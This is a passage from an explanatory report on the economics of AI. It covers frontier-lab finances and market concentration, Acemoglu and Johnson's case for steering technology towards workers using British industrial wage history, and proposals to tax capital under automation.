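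The leading labs have room to expand. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of operating compute. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would use about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, since the labs may run short of money or chips first.

These figures are better evidence of concentration in cloud computing than in models. Cloud owners can profit whichever lab wins, but they also compete with one another for the labs' business, and the high returns on compute may last only while chips are scarce. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build them. Only the one with distinctive models and high capital costs justifies the frontier labs' valuations, while chip and compute providers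 do well in all four.

### A frontier lab's accounts

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows how much a market leader earns and spends. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. In the second quarter, compute cost $5.6 billion, about half of the $11.6 billion in revenue. After other costs, the operating margin for the half-year was about 10%, excluding share-based pay and some other items.

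Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the half-year and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. This is the cost structure Korinek and Vipra describe, except that a lab has to keep paying for research to stay ahead. Prices were also far above running costs, so Anthropic's customers evidently did not regard rival models as identical or did not find it worthwhile to switch.

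The prospectus lists about $630 billion of compute contracts, 70% of them non-cancellable. Few newcomers could reserve this much capacity, but the contracts also expose Anthropic to a fall in demand. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June they were committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Those contracts make its revenue safer and make it harder for rivals to win the customers.

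Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter and its total commitments to $895.4 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue grew 47%, down from nearly 150% the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that spending on short-term compute turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. When computing capacity is scarce, some of the money from AI's growth therefore goes to the owners of the chips.

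### Can the leaders keep the profits?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what the leading firms can charge. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by early December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Being four months ahead still gives the leading firms a temporary monopoly on the newest abilities, which is worth more with customers who write complex software than with those who need emails summarised.

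The OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, though customers' bills may still rise because AI agents process far more text per task. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are becoming a commodity and that lasting profits will go to companies that find good uses for them. Falling prices are weak evidence for this, since running costs have fallen too. Anthropic's prices were not close to its running costs, as they would be if models were already a commodity.

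New competitors keep entering the market, but money does not guarantee that their models will be among the best. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its Muse Wonder model, released in October 2026, scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

OpenAI's difficulties show that an early lead can disappear. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Pejic (2026) reports in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. Pejic expects Anthropic and Google to pull ahead of their rivals, because Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market and Google owns its chips, cloud, models and distribution.

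If Pejic is right, turnover among the leading firms will leave fewer of them. Wheeler (2026) similarly warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weaker rivals in a crash. Heavy losses are therefore ambiguous evidence about whether a few firms will hold the market. They may mean that nobody can earn lasting profits from models, but online platforms also lost money for years before one or a few firms came to dominate their markets.

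### Measuring and protecting competition

Pejic cites an estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and it misses much of Google's business AI, which Google bundles with office software and cloud services.

Thomas (2026) argues in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* that market share is generally hard to measure. He examines revenue, the volume of text processed, downloads and web traffic, and finds it difficult to obtain comparable data that cover the whole market. Revenue figures leave out companies that run free models on their own servers. One download may lead to millions of uses or none, and web traffic figures exclude software that calls a model directly. Thomas concludes that competition authorities need to examine the effects on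 competition directly and need more research, especially surveys.

Korinek and Vipra propose different remedies for different sources of market power. Shared data would help newcomers, though it can conflict with privacy law. Common technical standards would make switching easier. Compulsory publication of research and prompt access to the leaders' best tools would help rivals keep up, but could also spread dangerous capabilities. They suggest countering the risks of vertical integration with stronger powers to block acquisitions, scrutiny of exclusive contracts, and a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms, as public utilities must. Price caps would need care. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges for both access and usage, so capping one fee shifts profit to the other.

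So far, competition authorities have mostly investigated and warned. In July 2024, the American, British and EU authorities issued a joint statement about concentrated control of AI's inputs and partnerships between firms. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on such partnerships in January 2025. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In a 2026 brief, the OECD still recommends close monitoring, measures to help systems work together, and scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships.

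The EU has the broadest existing powers under its Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on "gatekeeper" platforms. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Korinek and Vipra doubt that the Act works quickly enough for AI models, because a company has to meet its criteria for three years before it is designated. Anthropic overtook OpenAI less than three years after OpenAI and Microsoft held 69% of the market.

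## The case that political and technological choices decide who gains

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people choose what machines are for, and that those choices, rather than the technology itself, decide who gains. Economists often assume that higher productivity makes firms compete for workers, which pushes up wages, a belief the book calls the "productivity bandwagon". According to an online economics seminar's summary of Acemoglu's talk on the book (Markus Academy, 2023), wages rise in this way only if technology makes workers more productive and institutions give them a chance to benefit.

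### What one more worker is worth

Employers care about how much one more worker would add (marginal productivity), rather than average output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, explain that average output can rise without marginal productivity rising. Suppose 100 people in a warehouse pack 10,000 boxes a day. The owner then installs robots and keeps 20 people to supervise them. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 500, but a 21st supervisor would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise anyone's pay.

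Technology can automate tasks, but it can also create tasks that need people. Ford's factories automated much of car-making from the 1910s, yet they also needed more designers, technicians, machine operators and clerks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh would count such jobs as new combinations of old tasks. If they are right, new jobs protect workers only until machines can do the old tasks those jobs combine.

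Automation can help workers if it lowers prices enough to expand sales, because firms then hire more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Related industries may hire too, as oil, steel and chemical companies did when car production grew. Acemoglu and Johnson worry more about "so-so automation", which displaces workers but adds little output. At a self-checkout, for example, customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do. Groceries get hardly any cheaper, so shoppers have little extra money to spend on things that would create other jobs.

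A firm may automate even when this reduces the economy's output. Suppose it pays $40 an hour to a worker who could earn only $25 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $35. The firm saves $5 by switching, but the economy uses $35 of resources to free labour worth $25, a loss of $10. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

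### Cotton workers in industrial Britain

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn still had to be woven on handlooms, so for two decades weavers were in demand and earned good money (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

Then factories adopted the power loom. Handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, about twice the factory wage. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, while factory workers earned 124. Adjusted for inflation, the weavers' pay had more than halved and factory pay had fallen by about 10%, even though the cotton industry was booming.

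No other industry was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers, and they had little power to demand a share of the gains. The law barred workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson date the improvement for workers from about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work and they were gaining unions and votes.

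The paper's own figures suggest that the power loom was only partly responsible for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. A weaving family near Colne, in Lancashire, earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 27 in 1816. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and even in 1820 only 11,000 people wove in factories, compared with 240,000 at handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, so competition among them probably also lowered their pay.

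### The dispute over British wages

Historians disagree about whether British workers as a whole fell behind. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, wages rose by 123%, faster than the 90% rise in output per worker.

Other estimates of wage growth from 1780 to 1840 are much higher. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, quotes 46.5% from Gregory Clark, which would mean no lag, and 35% from Humphries and Weisdorf. Clark's figure differs from Allen's mainly because of prices. Bread took a large part of a worker's budget, and Clark inferred its price from the price of wheat, whereas Allen used recorded bread prices. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* instead uses the wages of people hired by the year,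 because daily wage records do not show how many days people worked.

Crafts accepts Allen's wage series but denies that labour's share fell. He puts it at 55.8% of national income in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while Britain produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Wages therefore rose slowly compared with the cost of living but kept up with the value of what workers produced, and labour's share depends on that second comparison. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, largely at the expense of landlords.

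Allen offers a rival explanation for the lag. In his model, new technology raised the demand for capital and so raised profits. Owners invested those profits, and wages rose quickly once investment had caught up. His explanation requires neither stronger unions nor a change in the kind of technology, and it resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model. Crafts adds that population growth roughly tripled, to 1.1% a year, which in earlier times would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

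The weavers' real incomes collapsed whichever price index historians use. Britain is therefore good evidence that workers in a large trade can lose for decades while their industry prospers, but much weaker evidence that automation shifts national income from labour to capital.

### Shared growth after 1945 and divergence after 1980

Median family income in the United States roughly doubled, after inflation, between 1947 and 1973. Automation was already widespread, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new factory and office tasks appeared about as fast as machines removed old ones. Unions were also strong. About a third of American workers belonged to one in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth now.

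In their account, the balance broke down some time after 1970. Automation continued at the same pace or faster, while fewer new tasks appeared, especially for people without a four-year degree. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) likewise finds that average real wages in Britain and America grew from 1840 until the 1970s, then stayed flat while wage inequality rose. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980. They also report that men who did not finish high school earn 15% less in real terms than in 1980.

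At first, this divergence was mostly between groups of workers. Labour's share of American business income held up until the early 2000s, so for two decades the losses of less educated workers coincided more with gains for better educated workers than with gains for owners.

### How wealth becomes influence

If the direction of technology is a choice, it matters who makes it. Acemoglu and Johnson think that wealth and past success give a few people the power to persuade others of what a technology is for. Their book gives the example of Ferdinand de Lesseps, who became famous for the Suez Canal and then persuaded French investors to fund a canal without locks in Panama. The plan was unsuited to the terrain, and the company collapsed in 1889, after some 20,000 workers had died.

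Acemoglu and colleagues write that the AI field is dominated by an ideology that treats AGI, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as its highest goal. Researchers and funders who share this goal build systems to replace people, and the profits give the companies' leaders more say over what comes next. Leading AI firms have also built their businesses around selling automation, so tools that make workers more valuable may threaten their main source of income. Market concentration makes this worse, even if prices are low, because fewer companies decide what to build.

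*Economists Being Economists*, a critical review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, questions who "we" refers to in Acemoglu and Johnson's book. The question is fair, because if the people who control a technology also shape opinion about it, others must be strong enough to choose differently. For nineteenth-century Britain, Acemoglu and Johnson's answer is trade unions and newly enfranchised voters.

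### What they expect from AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He estimated that firms would profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks and save 14.4% of the cost of each, and multiplied the two numbers. He based the savings estimate on experiments with early chat assistants.

Those inputs are out of date. Businesses now pay for agents that write software, and even in the most modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP by more by the start of 2030 than Acemoglu estimated it would raise productivity in ten years. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, though one quarter of data is not enough to tell how much AI contributed. Larger gains make AI less likely to be "so-so", but they do not ensure that workers share them. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the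 early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) repeats both of the book's conditions for AI.

In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues were still sceptical that AGI was close. They argued that AI would often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an automated system has to be almost flawless while a tool for an expert does not. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable. They also distinguished five kinds of technology and argued that only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. For example, a tool that helps novices do an expert's work benefits the novices but may lower the expert's pay.

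### Steering technology towards workers

Their first remedy is to tax labour and equipment equally. Suppose a worker costs $50 and a machine that does the same job costs $55. If the government taxes labour at 25% and equipment at 5%, the firm pays $62.50 for the worker and $57.75 for the machine, so it automates. If both rates are 15%, the worker costs $57.50 and the machine $63.25, so the worker keeps the job. Equal rates prevent this wasteful automation, but they wouldn't help the worker if the machine cost $10.

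They also want public money for AI that extends what workers can do, especially in health care and education, which together make up about 24% of American GDP. Such AI is hard to recognise in advance. Gans complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that the term has no clear meaning, and AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to plan.

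One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples supports the critics. They contrast an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results with the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and only the intention differs. A subsidy for a type of software could therefore fund either. Governments would have a better chance of helping workers where they fund the service and can set conditions for how employers use the tool, as in public schools.

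The third group of remedies would strengthen workers directly. Acemoglu and Johnson want to give workers a voice in how AI develops and to limit the use of untested AI in hiring, dismissal and surveillance. The 2026 paper adds legal protection against companies that copy workers' expertise. Bargaining works only while employers lose something if workers walk out, and payment for expertise works only while AI developers still need to learn from people.

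### When no direction keeps labour scarce

All these remedies become less effective if machines can do every task, including the new ones. Trammell and Patel accept that governments can encourage technologies that raise wages, but they call it "hopeless" to try to keep labour scarce for ever. The policy would have to hold even as rising wages made employers more tempted to replace people. It could still help for decades if full automation is far off.

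They propose taxing capital instead, at rates that rise with wealth, and especially taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave to heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. They doubt that taxing land and minerals would be enough, since natural resources account for only about 5% of global income.

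Countries would have to tax capital together because owners can move their investments. If capital earns 5% a year and an owner puts all new investment in a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the owner's capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes a year at most. Robot factories also need no local workforce, so owners can build them almost anywhere. A tax haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

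### Would workers pay the capital tax?

Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on capital would hurt workers while labour still matters, because savers can respond by saving less. Suppose they insist on 6% after tax. With a 25% tax, capital has to earn 8% before tax, so investment falls until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. With fewer machines, workers produce less and earn less.

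The table shows this calculation for an economy with a labour share of 60%, an elasticity of substitution of one and capital that does not wear out.

| Invented economy | No tax | 25% tax, savers insist on 6% | 25% tax, saving unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 82.5 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 49.5 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 57.8 | 70 |

If savers insist on their 6% return, workers end up worse off even if they receive all the revenue, whereas they gain a sixth if saving does not change. The actual outcome is probably in between, and closer to Albrecht's case over the long run.

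He also claims that workers lose more from the tax when machines can replace them easily, and that it would fail under full automation too. This seems wrong when machines are perfect substitutes for people, as at the end of Korinek and Suh's model. The wage then does not depend on the amount of capital, so a smaller capital stock does not reduce it. The tax would slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede, but it could still raise a great deal of revenue. If capital earned 50% a year, lost 30% to depreciation and savers wanted 3%, a tax of up to 85% on the remaining 20% would leave them willing to invest.

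A tax on economic rent should not deter investors. If a few AI firms earn large rents, taxing those rents would therefore avoid much of Albrecht's objection, provided the firms could still recover what they spent on research.

### Democracy without economic leverage

A capital tax also needs a government that will keep collecting it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have argued that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to workers who could organise. If so, workers might lose their political power once nobody needs their labour.

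Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. Redistribution would be easier in one respect, since the state would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to motivate them to work. They also suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that AI may give many more people the ability to destroy, for instance by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They do not want people to threaten each other with viruses, but they think societies could find a way to give everyone enough leverage to demand a say.

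One reader argued persuasively in a reply to their essay that such weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and would give the state a reason to control its population. Rulers with automated armies and offices would also depend less on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, so elections and courts would have to work without that support.

A capital tax would be easiest to pass while employers still need workers, but that is also when it is most likely to reduce wages. Governments could limit the harm to wages by first taxing economic rents and large inheritances, since taxing these discourages less investment.
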